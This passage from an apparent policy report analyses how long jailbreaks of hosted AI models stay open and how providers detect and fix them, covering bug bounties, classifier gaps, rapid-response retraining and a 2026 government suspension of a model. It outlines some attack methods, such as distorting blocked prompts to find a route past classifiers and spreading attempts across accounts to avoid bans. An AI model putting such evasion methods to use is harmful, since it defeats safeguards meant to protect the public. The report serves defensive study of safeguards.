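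### Who chooses the release date

Vendors decide when to release a patch, but their customers suffer most of the break-ins that happen in the meantime. Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues studied the economics of disclosure in 2004, and Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this conflict between vendors and customers in *Optimal Policy for Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In the 2008 model, a public body that learns of a flaw sets a deadline, after which it will publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that vendors usually release patches later than would be best for society, and that a shorter deadline can make them release patches sooner.

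A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why vendors are slow. Suppose that each day without a patch causes losses of L, that the vendor bears a share s of them, and that preparing the patch by day p costs K/p, because hurrying is expensive. The vendor's total cost is K/p + sLp, which is lowest when

p = √(K / (s × L))

The best date for society is √(K/L). A vendor that bears a quarter of the losses therefore takes twice as long as it should, and one that bears a ninth takes three times as long. These multiples depend on the assumed cost K/p, but any vendor that bears only part of the losses has too little reason to hurry.

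A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a reason to patch sooner, since publishing the flaw brings more attacks and angrier customers. It does the most good when the vendor meets it with a sound patch. If the vendor misses it, attackers learn about a flaw that owners can at best work around. If the vendor skips tests to meet it, owners get more faulty patches and become more reluctant to install the next one. A short deadline makes sense when attackers probably know about the flaw already, and a longer one when they probably don't and the repair is difficult, so no fixed number of days suits every flaw.

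## Which parameters the provider of a hosted model controls

Unlike most software vendors, the provider of a hosted AI model decides when to release a fix and when to install it. It also controls who may use the model and can switch it off. It has no control over when somebody finds a jailbreak, and may not notice that one has been found.

### Counting people instead of servers

For ordinary software, exposure is a number of system-days, because each unpatched server is a separate target. A hosted model is in effect a single system, and the victims of a jailbreak are usually elsewhere, for example at a company that an attacker breaks into with the model's help. The number that varies is how many people know the jailbreak and have an account on which it works. Exposure to a jailbreak is therefore easier to count in person-days. The expected harm over a year is then roughly

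new jailbreaks per year × days each one works × people able to use it × harm per person per day

Suppose attackers find four jailbreaks a year, each jailbreak works for 25 days, and ten people can use it. That makes 1,000 person-days a year, and halving any factor halves the total. Like Lohn and Jackson's calculation, this multiplies averages as if they were independent. If the jailbreaks that spread to the most people are also the ones the provider notices soonest, the product overstates the harm.

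The table translates each parameter of the software model and gives the provider's degree of control over it.

| Ordinary software | Hosted model | Provider's control | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of exploits | Arrival of new jailbreaks | Influenced | Refusal training, classifiers, account bans |
| Detection delay | Time until the provider learns of a working jailbreak | Influenced | Logs, bug bounty, threat intelligence |
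| Fix development delay | Time to build and test a better safeguard | Mostly controlled | Classifier update |
| Adoption rate | Share of remaining traffic that moves to the new safeguard per day | Controlled on its own servers | Central update |
| Number of vulnerable systems | Number of people able to use the jailbreak | Influenced | Account bans, restricted access, confidentiality |
| Danger per system-day | Harm per person per day | Influenced | Blocked topics, fallback to a weaker model |
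| Switching off the product | Withdrawing the model | Controlled, unless a government acts first | Suspension |
| Intruders who stay after the patch | Answers that attackers have already saved | Outside its control | None |

### How new jailbreaks arrive and how providers notice them

A provider can make jailbreaks harder to find, though it cannot stop people from looking for them. Classifiers help because an attacker learns from a blocked request only that it failed, not how close it came to succeeding. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a way around this called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how it works. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the system blocks and randomly distorts their text until some get through. The share that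 gets through serves as a score. The attacker then rewrites the attack to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortion, until the undistorted prompts get through too.

An attacker can search for jailbreaks by trial and error without access to the weights, but many attempts fail. A provider can look for accounts with an unusual number of blocked requests and close them, although an attacker with many accounts can spread the attempts out. Fixing one jailbreak may also prevent others. Anthropic observed in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that many of the jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses.

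Anthropic has used three main methods to shorten the detection delay, the first of which is monitoring its own logs. In May 2025 it planned to use offline monitoring to estimate how often people got past its real-time classifiers and to find the jailbreaks they used. By February 2026 it had given this monitoring lower priority for biological weapons because the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize".

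The company did not elaborate, but any system that searches a huge number of conversations for a few bad ones faces the same difficulty. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a two-stage monitor that Anthropic uses to look for misbehaviour by its own AI agents. The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. Without it, staff would have far too many alarms to read, but in two kinds of case it also discards most of the real problems.

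Under the terms Anthropic described in February 2026, its bug bounty pays people up to $45,000 for reporting a new universal jailbreak, and smaller amounts for less general ones. Approved participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a separate copy of the model, where the company can watch their attempts and train its safeguards on them. They have to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers would normally block, and software grades the answers. More than 100 people a month have taken part on average since May 2025. The payment has to compete with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere, so Anthropic watches for signs that buyers are offering more.

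Anthropic uses threat intelligence to find universal jailbreaks and stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a customer's account. It hires companies to search public forums and criminal marketplaces for them, and it also gets reports from outside testers. Thezvi concludes from the company's August 2026 risk report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

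The bounty, the market searches and the outside testers all depend on somebody revealing a jailbreak. An attacker who finds one and tells nobody would probably show up only in the logs, so giving the logs less priority leaves no obvious limit on how long a private jailbreak could last. Anthropic's searches of private forums had found no universal jailbreaks, but the company recognized that it could not tell whether none existed or its contractors had failed to get into the right forums.

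### Developing the fix and putting it into service

The fix development delay depends mostly on how many people the provider assigns to a fix and how much testing it requires. In May 2025 Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak, depending on the threat. One method is to have a language model write many variations of the jailbreak and then train a classifier to recognise them. Before significantly changing its classifiers, the company generally runs a separate bug bounty on the new version, which makes the fix slower but less likely to fail.

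A provider that needs to act quickly can also have its classifiers block a wider range of probably harmless requests, which may stop a jailbreak before anyone has worked out a precise fix. Anthropic, for example, can adjust this safety margin.

Hosting makes the most difference in deploying a finished fix. Once the provider replaces the classifier that checks each request, every user's next request goes through the new version. Nobody has to search for affected machines, as Log4j's users did, and no customer can postpone the update.

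Suppose the provider learns of a jailbreak after 20 days, develops a fix in 5 and deploys it over two hours. The jailbreak then works for just over 25 days. With Lohn and Jackson's mean adoption delay of 144 days, the average exposure would be 169 days. Faster adoption, which was the best way to reduce exposure in their model, could save at most two hours here, while detecting the jailbreak a week sooner would reduce exposure by a week for everyone.

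Central repair also removes one objection to releasing patches, that they reveal the flaw. When a provider updates a hosted model, outsiders cannot compare the new code with the old. They can see that a prompt has stopped working, but they can use what they learn only where the fix has not arrived.

The disadvantage is that a bad fix also reaches everyone at once. Users of a hosted model cannot wait for others to discover that a fix is faulty, as the administrators in Beattie and colleagues' paper could with patches. The provider can limit the damage by first trying a new classifier on a small share of traffic, which slows adoption slightly. Replacing the model is more disruptive because it also changes the answers to ordinary requests, and businesses may want time to test their products with the new version.

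Cloud software has the same advantage and the same limits. In August 2021 the security company Wiz told Microsoft about a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft cloud database service, that let one customer obtain the keys to other customers' databases. Microsoft disabled the faulty feature within 48 hours, and customers had nothing to install. But an attacker might already have copied the keys, and Microsoft could not replace them itself, so it asked thousands of customers to replace theirs.

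Such repairs used to leave few traces in public records. Until 2024, Microsoft did not issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws that required no action from customers. Measurements of patching speed based on CVE records therefore provide little information about cloud services, where patch adoption is fastest.

After a jailbreak, the provider can block an attacker's next question but cannot take back earlier answers. Ending access still removes much of the benefit if the attacker's project needs months of help. If the attacker needed a single answer, a fix the next day only prevents other people from getting it.

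### Limiting who can use a jailbreak and what they gain

A provider can reduce the number of people able to use a jailbreak even before it has a fix. The confidentiality agreement in Anthropic's bug bounty keeps reported techniques from spreading. Account bans remove people the provider has caught. Coin Insider describes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI to develop malicious software. The jailbreak still works after a ban, though, and the banned person may be able to open another account.

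A provider can restrict access in advance by offering its most dangerous capabilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Few people can then misuse those capabilities, but the checks take time and exclude some legitimate users.

Harm per person per day depends on how much the jailbroken model adds to what the attacker could do anyway. Anthropic limits this for Claude Fable 5 by using classifiers to flag cybersecurity requests and sending the flagged ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skills, but the same model without those classifiers scores far higher on tasks such as developing exploits. An attacker has to get past the classifiers to use that extra capability.

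Which requests the classifiers block also matters. Anthropic intends them to block all requests for things like ransomware. It also intends them to block exploit development, which security professionals do legitimately, until it has better ways to restrict that work to people it trusts. It allows many lower-risk tasks and blocks others as a precaution. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI poses a greater danger by making attackers faster at every stage of an attack than by helping them write exploits. If so, blocking exploit development alone would leave much of the harm per day unchanged. The provider also cannot control attackers' intentions or the other tools available to them.

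The provider of a hosted model can always end the exposure without a fix by withdrawing the model, and it may be able to limit the withdrawal to one feature or one group of users. Owners of ordinary software can sometimes turn off the vulnerable feature, but Huang and colleagues found a suitable setting for only a quarter of the flaws they checked. Withdrawal makes sense for as long as the harm the provider expects to prevent each day exceeds the value that users lose. Both are hard to estimate, especially in the first hours after a report.

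### Where central control has gaps

A central update protects only the traffic that passes through the updated safeguards. Earlier in this report, the 5% of owners who never installed a patch accounted for nine tenths of the average exposure over five years. A small share of uncovered traffic can likewise account for most of a hosted model's average exposure, and the provider may have left that traffic uncovered on purpose.

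In February 2026, for example, Anthropic used real-time classifiers for biological weapons on its newest large models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several earlier models had only lighter safeguards, mainly refusal training and usage rules, so updating the classifiers does not affect those models.

Anthropic's justification was that these models are less capable. It had removed the models' safeguards for a test in which people spent two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who had the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The gap between the two models supports treating them differently, but Sonnet 4 still helped somewhat, and even the people with Opus 4 made errors that would have ruined their plans.

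Some customers are exempt from the classifiers because their legitimate work would trigger them. According to the same report, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people were also exempt. Anthropic also offered US government users with security clearances a version without required classifiers, on isolated government networks. It set no limit on the number of these users beyond its capacity, and millions of people hold such clearances.

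Anthropic vets these organisations and monitors how they use the exemptions. Since November 2025, it has exempted only the individual employees of large organisations who need it, rather than the whole staff. The remaining risk grows with the number of exempt users, and Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions. As an invented example, if each user had a one in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing a key to someone who would, 10,000 users would create about a 10% chance of at least one such event each year.

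Partner clouds are a smaller problem. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to all three to confirm that the classifiers block the same content. But it acknowledged in 2025 that its offline monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks differed technically in some ways between platforms, so a fix may not reach all three at the same time.

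The largest known gap was unintentional. Anthropic employs outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details from the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests, so the usual reviews could not reveal the problem.

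Outside companies recruited and vetted these contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of these companies before April 2026. If all 50,000 contractors had access for the full eleven months, the gap amounts to about 17 million person-days, compared with 1,000 in the invented example of four jailbreaks a year. That comparison greatly exaggerates the danger, since hardly any contractors would have been looking for a weapon. However, any who were would not have needed a jailbreak, because the classifiers were not running.

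Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about what happened, but the check would have missed anything Sonnet 5 did not recognise as harmful.

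It is less reassuring about other gaps. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. Thezvi suspects that anyone who gets past the classifiers may well have found a route around them rather than a jailbreak. A bug bounty that tests only the classifiers cannot find such a route.

In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models that were not part of their work. For about two weeks, they could reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nearly all of the exposure came before detection. The 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the two weeks, so even an instant response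 would have made almost no difference.

Some gaps are on other organisations' computers. Anthropic gives outside testers access to unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, after incidents during such tests, it asked these organisations to commit to a set of best practices. It also extended offline monitoring to most of the AI agents its own staff use.

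Nearly all of these examples come from one company because it chose to publish them. The Next Web found no rival that had published a comparable disclosure about its own safeguards. OpenAI and Google may have fewer gaps, or they may have found or published fewer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to use its most drastic option, withdrawal. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

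Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, which makes Amazon's motives hard to judge from outside.

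The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

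The directive did not prohibit access by Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension took effect almost immediately. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that the programmer Simon Willison recorded one last successful request before the service began returning errors. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many AI models, also had to suspend access for all its customers.

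Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, and they feared that hostile actors could use it to get past the safeguards. According to CNAS, researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem and disable access immediately. The government did not publish its technical evidence.

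Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor flaws that were already publicly known, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It later reported that, in further tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

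Cybersecurity professionals argued in an open letter on 15 June that the directive took away defensive tools while attackers could keep using open-weight models, according to Tech Jack Solutions. CNAS objected more to the government's lack of a standing process for reproducing a reported jailbreak, comparing the result with what other models can do, and choosing a proportionate response.

The restrictions ended in stages:

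| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues its directive and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with partner clouds to follow |

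Bove puts the number of companies and federal agencies in the group approved on 26 June at more than 100.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The company also said government testers had examined the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extremely strong.

This disrupted legitimate use in two ways. The public lost access to Fable 5 for more than 18 days, after having had it for three. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair software flaws lost access for at least two weeks, and those outside the group approved on 26 June were still waiting on 30 June. Once Fable 5 returned, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that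 users had already complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive.

The benefit of the suspension depends on what attackers could have done with the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have got the same results from models that stayed available, including Anthropic's own, and the suspension prevented little or no harm. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and it tested only the flaws in Amazon's report, not anything else the technique might have revealed. A short suspension to check this could therefore have been reasonable. But running the same requests on other models probably takes days at most, and Anthropic had done some of this by the end of the first evening.

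Anthropic has since begun creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. These measures could reduce the time needed to detect jailbreaks and develop fixes, but they would not by themselves have narrowed the June suspension. CNAS lists several responses between patching a jailbreak and cutting off the public, including limiting access to users with a verified identity. Anthropic could not do that at short notice, so an order aimed at foreign nationals also shut out every American user.

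## How well and how fast jailbreaks are fixed once found

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix that brought the model back as one filter for one jailbreak technique. Such fixes follow a general procedure called rapid response, and its central step, retraining a classifier, can take less than an hour. Some real jailbreaks have taken much longer to fix, and fixing one can leave a close variant working.

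### From one jailbreak to a new classifier

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed the procedure because nobody had managed to build a model that resists every jailbreak. People had publicly broken one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues suggested that providers should expect jailbreaks, watch for them and block each one quickly:

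1. The provider observes a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model writes many variants of it. It first summarises how the example works, then applies the same approach to other harmful requests.
3. The provider retrains a classifier on these variants, mixed with harmless messages.
4. The provider checks how often the new classifier blocks harmless messages, and adjusts it if necessary.
5. The new classifier goes into service.

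Training the classifier on variants of a jailbreak, such as a thousand different harmful requests in the same disguise, teaches it to recognise the disguise. Training it on the original jailbreak alone, which contains only one request, would be closer to banning a phrase.

To test the idea, the researchers built RapidResponseBench, which runs six families of attack against three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). Some families hid the harmful request in a code or inside a harmless-looking task, one led up to it over several messages, and another used a second language model to keep rewording it. For each model, a separate classifier checked the user's message before the model processed it. The training and test attacks used different harmful requests, so a defence could not succeed by memorising the requests.

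Each family also had an altered version, to represent an attacker who adapts after a fix. For the family that used codes, for example, the altered version used a different code. The researchers compared five defences, all of which learned from the generated variants.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Further training on the variants | Best on both the original and the altered attacks |
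| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity score | A simple statistical model sorts messages by a numerical summary of their content | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples for the classifier | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks next to each message | Lost less on altered attacks than the previous two |
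| Added instruction | A language model writes a text to attach to every user's message | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

After seeing one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families more than 240-fold, and that of altered attacks more than 15-fold. The new attacks kept 0.4% of their original success rate and the altered attacks kept 6.4%, 16 times as much. This difference is easy to miss when the results are given as reductions of 99.6% and 93.6%.

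Adding variants cut the average success rate of attacks, original and altered together, from 12% to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at writing variants per family. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily as the models became more capable.

The benchmark assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, even if not in time to block the answer. In the experiment, an AI judge labelled the successes. The 240-fold reduction therefore applies only after detection, and an unnoticed jailbreak never reaches step 1.

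The altered attacks in the benchmark also weren't adapted to the new classifier, because the researchers had chosen them in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how a provider responds might design attacks to get around that response.

The classifier seemed to cause few problems for ordinary users, but the test was easy. The harmless messages came from a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations that had already been filtered for inappropriate content, and the classifier had been trained on messages from the same collection. A virologist's questions look much more like an attack than most of those conversations do.

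### The same method on attacks by people

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test closer to real use. The company took about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break an earlier version of its classifiers, and split them by date into two halves. It generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, a factor of about 20. This reduction is much closer to the benchmark's result for altered attacks than to its result for unaltered ones, perhaps because people vary their methods.

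Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the share of harmless content blocked on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more harmless examples from advanced biology would probably lower this rate. If each further retraining instead raised it by the same number of percentage points, five more would bring it to almost 40%.

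The people who wrote the second half of the prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so this test too doesn't show how they would respond to it. The 0.53% rate is also per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 190 on average to succeed, compared with nine before. In an exercise CNAS describes, testers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, or about 116 an hour. At that pace, 190 attempts take less than two hours.

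Real attempts are not independent, and one harmful answer is not a universal jailbreak. Still, a twentyfold reduction is more likely to slow a persistent attacker than to stop one. It helps most when combined with account bans, because 190 attempts from one account are much easier to notice than nine.

### What providers report about real repairs

In May 2025 Anthropic expected to adjust its classifiers within one to ten days in many cases. Attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might require new kinds of defence, which would take weeks to months.

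By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against its biological-weapons classifiers that had become public in the previous nine months. Bounty participants and outside testers had reported some privately, and the company had fixed all but the most recent. But these jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic didn't say how long, but given the earlier plan, some repairs probably took more than ten days.

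Retraining takes hours, so it cannot explain a delay of that length. Redesign may explain part of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that American and British government testers found. Anthropic patched some of them individually. But one universal jailbreak concealed harmful exchanges in a way the existing design could not detect, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Restructuring should protect against more attacks than a patch would, but it takes longer.

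The fixes OpenAI has published mostly come from tests around a model's launch. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that biology experts tried for a sustained period to break the model's safeguards. They got past the model's own training, but a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks, and the launched version blocked all the severe ones that OpenAI had verified.

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

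For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a routine of reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one common AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

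A jailbreak that testers report and the provider fixes before launch causes no public exposure, however long the repair takes. These cases therefore provide evidence about how well fixes work, but little about how long attackers could have used the jailbreaks.

The dates are clearer for Fable 5. The public could use the technique in Amazon's report for at most the three days before the suspension. Anthropic needed at most the next 18 days to fix it, since that period also included negotiations and government tests. If the company had kept the model online until the fix, the technique could have worked for about three weeks.

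Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor, because they worked only on requests that the classifiers block as a precaution or that could serve either attack or defence. Under its draft severity scale, the urgency of a repair would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can obtain it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not commit to a finishing time.

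### How long it takes to find the next one

Published searches for jailbreaks have ended very differently.

| Reported | System | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Earlier Anthropic classifiers, chemical weapons | Participants in a public challenge | Four people answered all eight questions, after 33 hours or more |
| January 2026 | Newer Anthropic classifiers | Testers | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |
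| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreak within six hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer tasks within days |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, cyberattacks | UK AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours |

Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it must have considered the institute's jailbreak too narrow to count as one.

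The searchers and the subjects changed between the searches in the table, which may explain some of the apparent increase in speed. The institute's staff are specialists, and government testers can receive help that attackers do not. For example, Anthropic has given them unprotected versions of its models, documents about its safeguards and direct access to classifier scores. Requests about cyberattacks are also harder to tell apart from legitimate work than requests about chemical weapons, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

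The times for successful searches also leave out the hours spent by people who failed. In the public challenge, the four winners needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Another 335 people got past the classifiers on the first question but never answered all eight. If each of them spent ten hours, the total including the winners' time would be about 3,550 hours, or almost 900 per winner.

A universal jailbreak did not make every new question easy. Participants who already had answers to seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work for the eighth.

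How often people find jailbreaks depends on how hard they are to find and how many people are looking. A tester who reports a jailbreak before any attacker finds it gives the provider a chance to fix it before it causes harm. According to a passage thezvi quotes from the August 2026 risk report, one of Anthropic's goals is for its own staff to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined.

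### How often at least one jailbreak works

Rapid response faces a stream of jailbreaks, so it should be judged by how often at least one is open. Suppose new jailbreaks become available to attackers at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each stays open for an average of W days before a fix is in service. Over a long period of T days, about λT jailbreaks appear and each adds an average of W days, for a total of λTW jailbreak-days. Dividing by T gives the average number open at any moment, λW.

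If the arrivals are independent, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events. The chance that none is open is then exp(−λW), so at least one is open for this share of the time:

1 − exp(−λW)

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and takes an average of three days to close, λW is 0.1 and at least one jailbreak is open 9.5% of the time. If closing it takes 30 days, λW is 1 and at least one is open 63% of the time.

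| Average time open (W) | One new jailbreak a year | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 3% | 13% |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 10 days | 3% | 28% | 76% |
| 30 days | 8% | 63% | 99% |

Exposure depends only on the product of how often new jailbreaks appear (λ) and how long each takes to fix (W), so halving either one helps equally. If one appears each week on average, at least one is open most of the time, even if each is fixed in ten days.

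In May 2025 Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". In the formula, being exposed on 10% to 20% of days corresponds to a λW of about 0.11 to 0.22. To stay within that limit with one such jailbreak a month, the company would have to close each within about three to seven days. If each took ten days to close, a new one could appear at most once every 45 to 95 days, and if each took 60 days, as a redesign might, at most once every 9 to 19 months.

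By this measure Anthropic did better than it expected, because it knew of no such jailbreak in the following nine months. But the measure excludes jailbreaks that only a few people know about. For those, W includes the detection delay, which may be long.

W is an average, so a few slow fixes can dominate it. Suppose one jailbreak appears each month, and the provider closes nine out of ten in three days but overlooks the tenth for 300 days. The median repair time is three days, but the average is almost 33, and at least one jailbreak is open 66% of the time. Without the overlooked jailbreaks, that share would be under 9%. A provider that publishes only its median repair time could therefore look much safer than it is.

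Anthropic has had one gap of about that length, when contractor traffic went unfiltered for eleven months, according to The Next Web. If the company's output classifiers are down and harmful questions get answered, its May 2025 rule counts that period as somewhat like one in which a universal jailbreak is available, but worse.

Jailbreaks may also arrive in groups, for example when someone invents a new way to search for them. If three appear together every 90 days on average, and the provider fixes all three after 30 days, the average number open is still one. But at least one is open only 28% of the time, compared with 63% if they arrive separately, so grouped arrivals are less useful to an attacker who needs just one.

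The formula also describes an attacker who learns of every jailbreak immediately. For an attacker who hears of one in ten, at random, λ is a tenth as large. If one new jailbreak appears each month and each takes 30 days to close, that attacker has a working one 9.5% of the time. Confidential reporting can therefore reduce an attacker's opportunities as much as a faster fix can.

### When the fix stops one variant but not the next

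So far each fix has been complete. Suppose instead that, with probability q, attackers find a variant that still works after a fix, and that the provider needs another W days to close it. The second fix has the same chance of leaving a third variant, and so on. Each original jailbreak then causes this many open days on average:

W + qW + q²W + … = W / (1 − q)

With one new jailbreak a month and three days per repair, the results are:

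| Chance that a variant survives (q) | Open days per original jailbreak | Share of time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 6 | 18% |
| 90% | 30 | 63% |

A provider that repairs in three days but leaves a usable variant nine times out of ten is as exposed as one that takes 30 days and repairs completely. Whether attackers find the variant the same day or a month later doesn't change the long-run share of open days, since the total number of open days is the same. If every repair leaves a usable variant (q = 1), the provider never fixes the jailbreak completely.

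For ordinary software, Li and Paxson's estimate of about 7% incomplete fixes would lengthen the exposure by only about 8%. Jailbreak fixes are probably incomplete more often. A programmer can often remove the faulty line of code, but a classifier learns an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples. CNAS notes that better data can sharpen this boundary but that no model generalises perfectly, so attackers can keep looking for its errors.

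Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that government testers had built a system that refined a weaker jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. A provider that generates variants to train its classifier is therefore competing with attackers who can do the same.

However, Anthropic found that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely different ones, and it expected its safeguards to become more robust as it made more repairs. If so, λ falls over time, which could offset a fairly high q.

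The choice between a narrow fix and a broad one depends on both W and q. Suppose a narrow fix takes three days and leaves a variant 90% of the time, while a redesign takes 20 days and leaves one 10% of the time. With narrow fixes, the original jailbreak and its variants stay open for an average of 30 days in total, compared with about 22 days with redesigns, so the slower repair is better. A provider can also deploy the narrow fix first to limit use of the original technique while it works on the redesign.

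Broad fixes tend to block more legitimate work. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI accepted that they would also block some harmless requests, which users can retry on a less capable model.

Tests that repeat the reported attack cannot measure q. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, not the next variation. A better test is to give the repaired system back to the people who broke it and time how long they take to break it again. The repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 came close to this. If OpenAI repaired the reported jailbreaks between rounds, the institute's success in every round suggests that q was high, at least for testers of that skill.

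## How long a jailbreak can stay open before serious harm

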